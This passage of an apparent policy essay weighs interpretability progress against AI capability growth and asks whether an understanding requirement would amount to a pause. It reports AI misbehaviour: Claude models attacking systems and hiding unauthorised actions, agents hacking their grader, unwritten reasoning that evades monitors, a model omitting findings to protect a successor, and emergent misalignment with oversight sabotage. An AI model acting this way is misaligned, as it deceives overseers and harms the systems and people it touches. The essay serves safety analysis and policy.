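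The two figures do not measure the same thing, because the models, tools and definitions all changed in the three years between them. The roughly fiftyfold difference therefore does not show how much the share of legible neurons rose. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, bases the estimate on preliminary audits, and accepts that it depends on what counts as one job. Still, the difference is too large to dismiss. He also reports similar results in models with trillions of weights. When he trained improved versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, their neurons remained broadly legible.

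Tigges and colleagues supplied the more detailed evidence by studying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In each layer, the chosen experts together contained 4,096 neurons. The team kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92 per cent to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

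This makes each prediction easier to study, because a researcher can start with a few hundred neurons in each layer instead of thousands. The other 92 per cent may still matter for other predictions, because the strongest neurons differ from token to token. A neuron that does nothing for a sentence about chemistry may be essential for one about football.

The team also tested its written descriptions of neurons by having a model use them to predict how strongly each neuron would fire. Replacing a neuron with these predictions undid about 73 per cent of the damage that the best possible predictions could have undone. This result applies only to strong activations, but it is better evidence for a description than the fact that it sounds right, because it shows that predictions based on the description can partly replace the neuron.

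### What happens in larger models

The pruning results came from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, the researchers measured how many neurons they had to keep on each token for the prediction error to rise by no more than the same 2.9 per cent.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many. The same pattern appeared in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

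| Family | Smallest and largest model, by number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

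These numbers give some support to both sides. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many weights as the smallest but needs only about 20 times as many neurons, so the work of describing active neurons grows more slowly than the model. But describing how neurons affect each other is harder than describing them separately, because 14,000 neurons form about 98 million pairs that might interact, and 286,000 form about 41 billion. Most pairs probably do not matter, but researchers still have to find the ones that do.

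inneratom-ai also found that part of the tidiness in Goodfire's model may come from how the team measured it. The model has a "shared expert" that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it alone. Once the researchers counted its neurons too, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of about 8 per cent. When they ranked all the neurons together, 12 per cent were enough.

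The router may also make an expert's neurons look specialised, whatever they do, by sending that expert mostly similar tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the researchers grouped the tokens with an ordinary sorting method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as specialised. They have not yet tried this on the model Goodfire studied, where the router's choice depends much less on what the token is, so the criticism may not apply there.

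The researchers' choice of texts is a harder problem for safety. A 2.9 per cent rise in error is an average, so pruning could destroy an ability that the model uses once in 100,000 prompts without noticeably changing the figure. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) proposes trying the methods on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and checking whether the explanations of the model's behaviour are more informative than simply reading the prompt. Someone deciding whether to release a model would care most about these unusual cases.

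### Neurons as evidence about facts and faults

Two studies from Anthropic's Fellows Program further support Goodfire's view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that neurons look confusing partly because researchers have concentrated on what makes them fire. For example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. The connection is the word "John", which the neuron adds to the output.

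They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also meant roughly the same thing in most layers, which would make it easier to follow information through the model. But facts were spread across neurons, so they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

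Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on examples. Changing a model's behaviour through its neurons worked about as well as existing methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had added to models through further training.

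Their most useful finding for a regulator is that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are training methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, seemed to hide it instead. A developer who only asked the model questions might conclude that the knowledge was gone, while someone who examined its neurons could find evidence that it was still there.

Together, the Goodfire and Anthropic studies make it plausible that people will be able to describe most of a large model's neurons individually. None of the studies predicts how a whole model would behave in an important new situation. That would require explaining how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together on each token and how their effects build up over thousands of tokens.

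### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has also stopped making a complete account of how models work its main aim. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on breaking models into understandable parts and working out how those parts produce behaviour. Over the past year it has moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

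Part of the reason is that Anthropic needs answers about models it already has. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was computing when it acted and which details of the situation influenced it. The team now works on tracing these causes and on monitoring activations for misaligned reasoning that the model does not write down. It also continues basic research into how models think and how training on one task affects their behaviour on others.

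Researchers have struggled to give a complete account of how a model works, but they have had more success translating activations into readable text. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for deployed models on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This admission is important because the team knows the tools better than any outsider and has no obvious reason to understate how well they work.

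Anthropic's goal is to have tools that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If that meant before 1 January 2027, the company will almost certainly miss it. Tools that met the goal would be good enough to rely on, and four weeks before the deadline the team was not willing to rely on the tools it had.

If Anthropic has until the end of 2027, the new priorities should help, because the goal is to detect problems, which does not require explaining the whole model. Research that takes 6 to 18 months would produce results between June 2027 and June 2028, so some could arrive in time. By the end of 2027, Anthropic might well detect most problems of kinds it has already seen, especially in models similar to those it has studied. It is much less likely to be able to show that it reliably detects most problems of all kinds, including those nobody has anticipated.

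### How fast the models are improving

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that AI as a whole was further ahead than interpretability and moving very quickly. The best recent evidence of how quickly AI is moving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in the research.

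A doubling in the pace of progress means that an interpretability tool that takes a year to develop will arrive after two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The estimate covers one company and tasks with clear goals, so it may overstate how fast models are improving at messier work. Outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

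The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the contributing forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Before the update, the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave even odds that such AI would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

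Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one company, so the forecast may depend on much the same facts as METR's assessment and should not count as fully independent support. The forecast is also not very stable, since a single update can move it by more than a year. But if it is even roughly right, very powerful systems will arrive well before 2030, the earliest date by which Amodei was willing to bet on a mature "brain scan".

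### Reasoning that models do not write down

Interpretability researchers also have more to do than they did a year ago, because models' written reasoning has become a less complete record of their thinking. Written reasoning is useful for monitoring because a language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. If a problem takes too many steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them, and a person or another AI system can read those results.

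More capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Suppose a plan to sabotage a piece of code takes ten steps, and a model has to write down eight of them. A monitor then has eight chances to notice the plan. If a later model writes down only two steps, the monitor's chances fall to two, and those steps may be harmless on their own. Interpretability tools would have to recover the six missing steps from the activations to leave the developer no worse off. A team could therefore make real progress with its tools and still see less of the model's reasoning than before.

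Monitoring may still be useful despite the decline. A model that can plan without writing may still write down its reasoning on longer tasks, and developers can avoid training methods that encourage it to hide or disguise that reasoning. Unwritten reasoning must also exist in the activations, where a good enough tool could find it. But such a tool would have to work on every model the developer deploys, whereas anyone who can read English can already check written reasoning.

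### Whether automated interpretability would close the gap

The best hope for interpretability to keep pace may be to automate it with the same AI that is making models improve faster. Goodfire already uses AI agents to write and test descriptions of neurons, because no human team could describe millions of them by hand. Much of this work also divides easily into small tasks, so thousands of agents can study different neurons at the same time without training a new frontier model.

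There is some evidence that agents can do more than write labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that agents with readable translations of activations did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without them. tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (2026), argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. If so, a developer could use an older model it trusts to examine a newer one it doesn't trust.

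The argument draws on the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. If that is true, a weaker model should recognise many of a stronger model's concepts. It is least likely to recognise concepts that only the stronger model has, and those may matter most for a new danger.

Automation could also widen the gap, because developers will use it to build better models too. Capabilities researchers have an advantage because they can usually test a change by checking whether it raises the model's score, so an agent can try thousands of changes and keep the good ones. An agent that explains a neuron has no known correct answer to check against, so its explanation may be convincing but wrong.

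*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) shows that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Agents could produce millions of such explanations very quickly. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately run a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

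How much automation helps each side depends largely on what it cannot speed up. If a fraction *h* of the work has to continue at its old pace, and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Suppose AI does most research tasks 20 times faster, but people must still check explanations, which used to take 20 per cent of the time in interpretability research. Interpretability research would then move about four times faster. If only 5 per cent of capabilities research had to continue at its old pace, capabilities research would move about ten times faster, and the gap would widen. But if half of the time in capabilities research was spent waiting for large training runs that AI could not shorten, capabilities research would less than double in speed, and interpretability would gain on it.

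METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled at Anthropic is closer to this last case. It would be encouraging if interpretability had accelerated more than that, but the number of neurons agents have labelled doesn't establish that it has.

Checking will also get harder if people have to trust the agents. A model acting to protect a newer version of itself could leave out an incriminating finding, and an honest model might miss a fault it shared. A developer could reduce both risks by using agents based on different models, planting faults to see whether the agents report them, and having people repeat a random sample of the work. These checks all require human work, which automation speeds up least.

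### Measurements that would tell

Researchers appear to be getting better at detecting particular faults, but they are probably getting further from a complete account of the newest models. The evidence for both judgements is thin, because the most common figures measure how much work researchers have done rather than how well they understand the newest model. Figures such as 30 million features or 90 per cent of neurons can rise even if researchers get no better at finding a dangerous fault.

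A more useful measure would be how long auditors take to reach a fixed standard on each new frontier model. They might have to find 90 per cent of the severe faults planted in copies of the model, without flagging many clean copies. If this took 12 months for one model, 9 for the next and 6 for the one after that, interpretability would be catching up, even though each model had been in use for some time before anyone understood it to that standard. If the times rose instead, interpretability would be falling behind, however many features researchers had found. Each test would need to include new kinds of fault, because developers could otherwise build tools that detected only the old ones.

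Researchers could also ask agents to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, both with and without access to its activations. If the activations improved the predictions at least as much for each new model as for the last, the tools would be keeping up. The agents should also try to describe neurons in a version of the network with random weights. If they produced convincing descriptions for 90 per cent of neurons in the trained model and 60 per cent in the random one, the 90 per cent figure would mostly measure how easily the agents, or the people judging them, were convinced. Tigges and colleagues ran a related check, comparing neurons with random directions in the model.

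To track how much models rely on written reasoning, a developer could report the hardest problems each model can solve without writing anything down, and the share of intermediate steps its tools can recover from the activations. If the problems got harder while that share fell, people would be able to follow less of the model's reasoning through either its written output or its activations. Developers could publish these results with each release, and METR could ask how many hours people spent checking them when it next measures how fast a company's research is moving.

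## Whether an understanding requirement would be an indefinite pause

If interpretability is falling behind the newest models, frontier models might never meet an understanding requirement. Critics say such a rule would be an undeclared halt to AI development. No frontier model would pass a strict requirement today, and nobody can say what would count as passing. Because developers could not meet the requirement, or even plan to meet it, it would have the same effect as a ban.

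Some people want an indefinite pause. The Statement on Superintelligence openly calls for a prohibition. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) wants governments to seek an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. People who hold this view don't need to present a halt as a technical standard. But legislators who want AI development to continue could vote for a standard without realising they were voting for a ban.

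The claim that nobody can say what passing would look like is true of only some standards. A regulator could set a pass mark for an audit of planted faults, but not for a complete account of a model, because nobody knows how to tell when an account is complete.

Westover worries more that a vague rule would be too weak than that it would cause an overlong pause, which the post lists only as a minor concern. Under the kind of rule the post criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development until it has dealt with their objections. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let companies continue, so they would probably approve dangerous models.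 An understanding requirement with no clear test could therefore be too weak or halt development for too long, depending on who applied it.

### How long a bar would last

Suppose a bar on releasing new frontier models begins on 1 January 2027. Its length depends mainly on what developers have to show.

| What the developer must show | When the bar could end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that reliably detect most model problems | End of 2027, if Anthropic meets its goal | About 1 year |
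| The mature "brain scan" that Amodei expected within five to ten years of April 2025 | April 2030 to April 2035 | 3¼ to 8¼ years |
| A complete account of the model | No date | Unknown |

A requirement to give true reasons for single decisions would not cause a general halt, because it would affect only lending and similar uses.

One year is optimistic, because Anthropic may well miss its goal. A legislator might give Anthropic a 50% chance of meeting it, and otherwise expect the pause to last until late 2032, the middle of Amodei's range. The expected length of the pause would then be (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 5.75), or nearly three and a half years.

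The effect also depends on whether the bar covers training or only public release. A bar on training would let interpretability researchers work on models that no longer change. If the bar covers only release, developers can keep building better models in-house and researchers have to keep catching up, so the bar could last indefinitely without pausing development. Westover adds that blocking releases would leave the public less aware of what the newest models can do.

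### Two halts that had conditions

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria, until someone had assessed the hazards. About 140 people attended the international meeting they proposed, held at Asilomar in California in February 1975, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk. For riskier experiments, these included more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

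The European Union's halt on new genetically modified crops lasted much longer. The EU approved none from October 1998 until May 2004, although no law had imposed a moratorium. In June 1999 five governments announced that they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling the crops and tracing them through the food chain. The EU passed a stricter law on releasing modified organisms in 2001, but several governments kept blocking approvals until it also passed the labelling and tracing rules in 2003. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. The halt ended when the European Commission approved imports of a modified sweetcorn, but the EU did not approve another modified crop for cultivation until 2010.

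The biologists set a condition that laboratories could meet by building something. They planned a meeting from the start, they wanted to resume their own work, and a single agency could write the rules for most US researchers. In Europe, a minority of governments could block approvals. They had little reason to hurry, because mad cow disease had damaged public trust in food regulators and few shoppers saw any benefit in the new crops.

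Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that an understanding requirement would last longer if ministers had to decide whether scientists knew enough about AI. Such a requirement would resemble the European halt. A requirement that named a test, a body to judge it and a date for review would be closer to the American halt.

The recombinant DNA case also counts against making understanding a condition for deployment. The biologists resumed work while they still knew little about the hazards, because they trusted containment. Frontier developers could similarly limit what a model can access, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that such limits can fail.

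### From pausing to pacing

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Developers were to use the time to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit. The letter also called for research to make AI more interpretable, among other aims. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major developer paused. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but gave no test for deciding when to resume.

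Amodei thought this pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the extra time. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

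He therefore wanted another year or two of research on current models before AI reached critical levels of capability. The delay would also give the public longer to debate how to use the technology. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check whether it was keeping its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult.
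- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training.

Employees of the frontier companies had used the same word two months earlier in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with 1,386 signatories. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The aim is to give governments and companies the option of slowing down to gain time, but the letter does not ask anyone to do so yet. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless someone can turn it off.

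In his November essay, Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are still competition from authoritarian states and the benefits of AI, along with his belief that developers can build it safely. He proposes legislation with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
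- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- Models that reached certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

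He wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas.

The last element is itself a conditional halt. Amodei opposes stopping the whole field but accepts stopping a particular model. His proposal faces the same objection as an understanding requirement, because someone has to decide how much improvement is enough. In June 2026 he wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, perhaps relatively soon, and might then need more aggressive regulation.

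*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports several steps that Anthropic has taken on its own. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It will use the time to protect the weights better and improve alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on making future models more capable. It is also moving more than 100 staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

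None of these steps commits Anthropic to understanding the next model any better before training it, and Anthropic alone decides whether it has made enough progress to resume. The delay shows that a leading developer can postpone a model without an immediate penalty from investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. Investors might react differently to a delay of several years.

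### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it learns when training starts.

Waiting before using each new model for research would have a larger effect. Lifland expects a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress to delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, Lifland expects delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about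 four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new model, but it is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These two sets of estimates agree partly because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other. If they are roughly right, the waiting periods would not provide the year or two that Amodei wants. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) think that limiting the computing power used for capabilities research could gain about a year. From January 2027, companies could use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power for this research, and independent auditors would check how they used the rest. A regulator could enforce this without judging how well anyone understood a model,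 but Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to make AI safe.

Some critics think Amodei should stop rather than slow down. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

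Others suspect that the leading companies are protecting themselves from competition. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". An understanding requirement could protect them even more, because a company with a large interpretability team could comply more easily. Anthropic has such a team and already hopes to profit from it. A government could reduce this problem by making developers share the tools they used to meet the requirement.

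People also disagree about whether development would resume after a long halt. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) considers this risk low because people are unlikely to forget about something so useful. KatjaGrace also thinks stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much.

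The European halt gives wolajacy some support, since approvals for cultivation remained rare long after the new rules were in place. But Europeans had never relied on the unapproved crops, whereas many people and businesses already use AI. If existing models stayed on sale during a halt, developers would also still have revenue and investors would have a reason to stay. The danger of a permanent stop therefore seems small for a bar of about a year and much harder to dismiss for one that lasts until 2035.

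### If others carry on

A company that stops alone may achieve little, because its competitors can continue. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a pause that would begin only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could verify that the others had done so. An understanding requirement in national law would address part of this problem because, unlike a voluntary promise, it would bind every company in the country. It could also keep foreign models that nobody understands off the national market, but it could not stop developers abroad from training them.

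For the United States, the main worry is China. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the November essay, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei says US laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Suppose the lead is nine months and a one-year bar stops all training by US companies. If Chinese companies kept up their present pace, they would catch up after nine months and be three months ahead when the bar ended.

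But Chinese companies might not keep up that pace. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If, for illustration, they moved at half their present pace, they would need 18 months to catch up, and the United States would still be ahead after a year. However, copying is most useful for catching up, so the slowdown might not be noticeable until Chinese companies had nearly closed the gap.

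Even at half pace, they would be almost a year ahead by April 2030, the earliest date for Amodei's "brain scan". A country might therefore impose a one-year bar alone, but a bar lasting several years would need an international agreement or a willingness to lose the lead. Lifland reaches a similar conclusion about slowing down in general. He hopes that the early pause he favours would show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position, and Lifland's plan would risk this if the talks dragged on.

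A bar on release alone would reduce the US lead less, because US companies could continue improving their models in-house, although they would have less revenue to fund that work. It would also do less for safety, because it would not cover the research that worries Amodei most.

### Whether the requirement would speed up the research

Supporters can reply that the dates in the table assume today's level of effort. If developers had to explain a new model to some standard before selling it, they would spend much more on interpretability. Anthropic's recent transfers show that a company can move experienced staff out of capabilities work when it has a reason to.

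US car regulation is an encouraging precedent. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90 per cent within about five years, although they did not yet have the technology to do it. The companies protested and won extensions, but the requirement did produce the technology. Most new cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year, and the industry met the full standards in the early 1980s, several years after the original deadline.

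Regulators could measure exhaust emissions, though, and they have no comparable way to measure understanding. A company that needed to pass an interpretability test would look for the easiest explanation that satisfied it. It might also train its models to pass the test, which Yudkowsky and Amodei both warn could hide faults. More money might not make checking explanations faster if people still had to do much of it themselves.

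The incentive also depends on how difficult the standard is. A developer that expected to pass an audit of planted faults within a year would have a strong reason to hire interpretability researchers. If the law required a complete account of how the model works, the developer might decide it could never pass and instead spend its money on changing the law or moving abroad. A long bar on deployment could also reduce the income that pays for interpretability research.

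A government could create some of the same demand for interpretability without barring deployment. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that federal agencies favour more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses, and count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. It also suggests advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone succeeds in developing it. These incentives would be weaker than a bar, but developers could keep selling models while they worked on interpretability. The government would still need a way to rank systems by how well people understood them, which the memo acknowledges is currently difficult.

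## Whether looking inside would have caught failures before release

An understanding requirement takes time and money, so its supporters need to show that examining a model's internals would prevent failures that ordinary testing misses. One way to check is to look at past failures. An internal examination could have stopped one of them only if the tools of the time could detect the fault inside the model. Somebody also had to look for that fault, or use a method that could find faults nobody had thought of. The warning then had to stand out from false alarms, and the developer had to act on it.

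All four conditions have to hold, so their chances multiply. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a tool can read a fault, a 50 per cent chance that auditors point it at the right thing, a 60 per cent chance that they recognise what they find, and a 50 per cent chance that the developer then acts. The chance of preventing the failure is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 12 per cent. A tool that could read every fault would raise this only to 15 per cent if the other chances stayed the same.

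### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

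OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had looked beneficial when tested separately but worked badly together. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but it had not asked these testers to look for it, and none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI chose the good test results over the expert testers' impressions and launched the model. It later said this was "the wrong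 call".

Researchers could probably have read sycophancy from the model's activations. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* describes a suitable method, which Anthropic published in August 2025, and mentions ChatGPT's sycophancy as the kind of trait it could target. Researchers record a model's activations when it shows a trait and when it does not, and subtract one average from the other:

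**v** = average activations with flattery − average activations without it.

The result is a direction, **v**, in the space of activations. To check an update, a developer could ask the old and new versions the same questions and measure how far each version's activations lie along **v**. A large increase would suggest that the update had made the model more sycophantic. The full method came too late for the April update, but Nina Panickssery and colleagues had already used similar subtractions in 2023 to raise and lower sycophancy in Llama 2.

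The greater difficulty is that nobody at OpenAI was measuring sycophancy before launch. Anyone who had thought of computing this direction could more simply have asked another model to grade the answers for flattery. OpenAI recognised the behaviour from just two days of early use. A measurement of the model's internals might have carried more weight than the testers' impressions, but a score on a behavioural test would have too.

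### Comparing a model before and after training

Interpretability would have been more useful if it could have revealed an unwanted change that nobody was looking for. OpenAI was working on such a method and studied GPT-4o, among other models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others. For example, after they trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

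The researchers began with a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, and ran the same 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after the bad training. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen and kept the top 1,000. They then strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it misbehaved. Ten features had the strongest effects, and suppressing them in the misaligned models reduced the bad behaviour. The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. In their main comparison, the rise in this feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones.

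Wang and colleagues' most important result for deployment came from mixing good and bad training examples. When only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the model still scored zero on the behavioural test for misalignment. The score rose above zero only when at least 25 per cent of the examples were bad for health advice, or 75 per cent for computer code. They also trained a model to cheat on coding problems. It scored zero on the main test too, but the feature was more active, and the model showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests. An internal measurement can therefore reveal a fault that a reasonable behavioural test misses.

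Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that brought it out, and the training was short and narrow. When they ranked features using only the training examples, without those prompts, the toxic persona feature and three related to sarcasm still ranked in the top 100. But an auditor would have had to pick out these four from the other 96, and the researchers do not know how well anyone could establish which features caused harm without the prompts. The GPT-4o update combined many changes, so a similar list would probably have included many harmless differences.

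An early warning is also hard to act on. At 5 per cent bad data, the developer would have had a suspicious internal reading from a model that passed its misalignment test. To hold the model back, the developer would have had to trust the reading over the test, when nobody knew how often such readings were wrong.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes using such features as an early-warning system, and also monitoring features for good traits such as candour. A fall in candour features would have been a more relevant warning about sycophancy than a rise in villainy features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* supports monitoring good traits, because it reports that misalignment also involves a drop in other features and that strengthening some of them can make a misaligned model behave well again.

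Later research suggests that the method also works on models other than GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that bad training amplified a small set of persona features in four open models, and that changing individual features could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. But the comparison finds only existing features that have become stronger or weaker, so it could miss one that formed during the new training.

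OpenAI published its first results with this method seven weeks after it withdrew the sycophantic update. It may have had much of the method in April, but it had not yet shown publicly that the method worked, and the features it found were not about flattery. Using the method to compare the model before and after the update might have caught the problem, but a simple test for sycophancy would have been much more likely to catch it.

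### Grok's instructions

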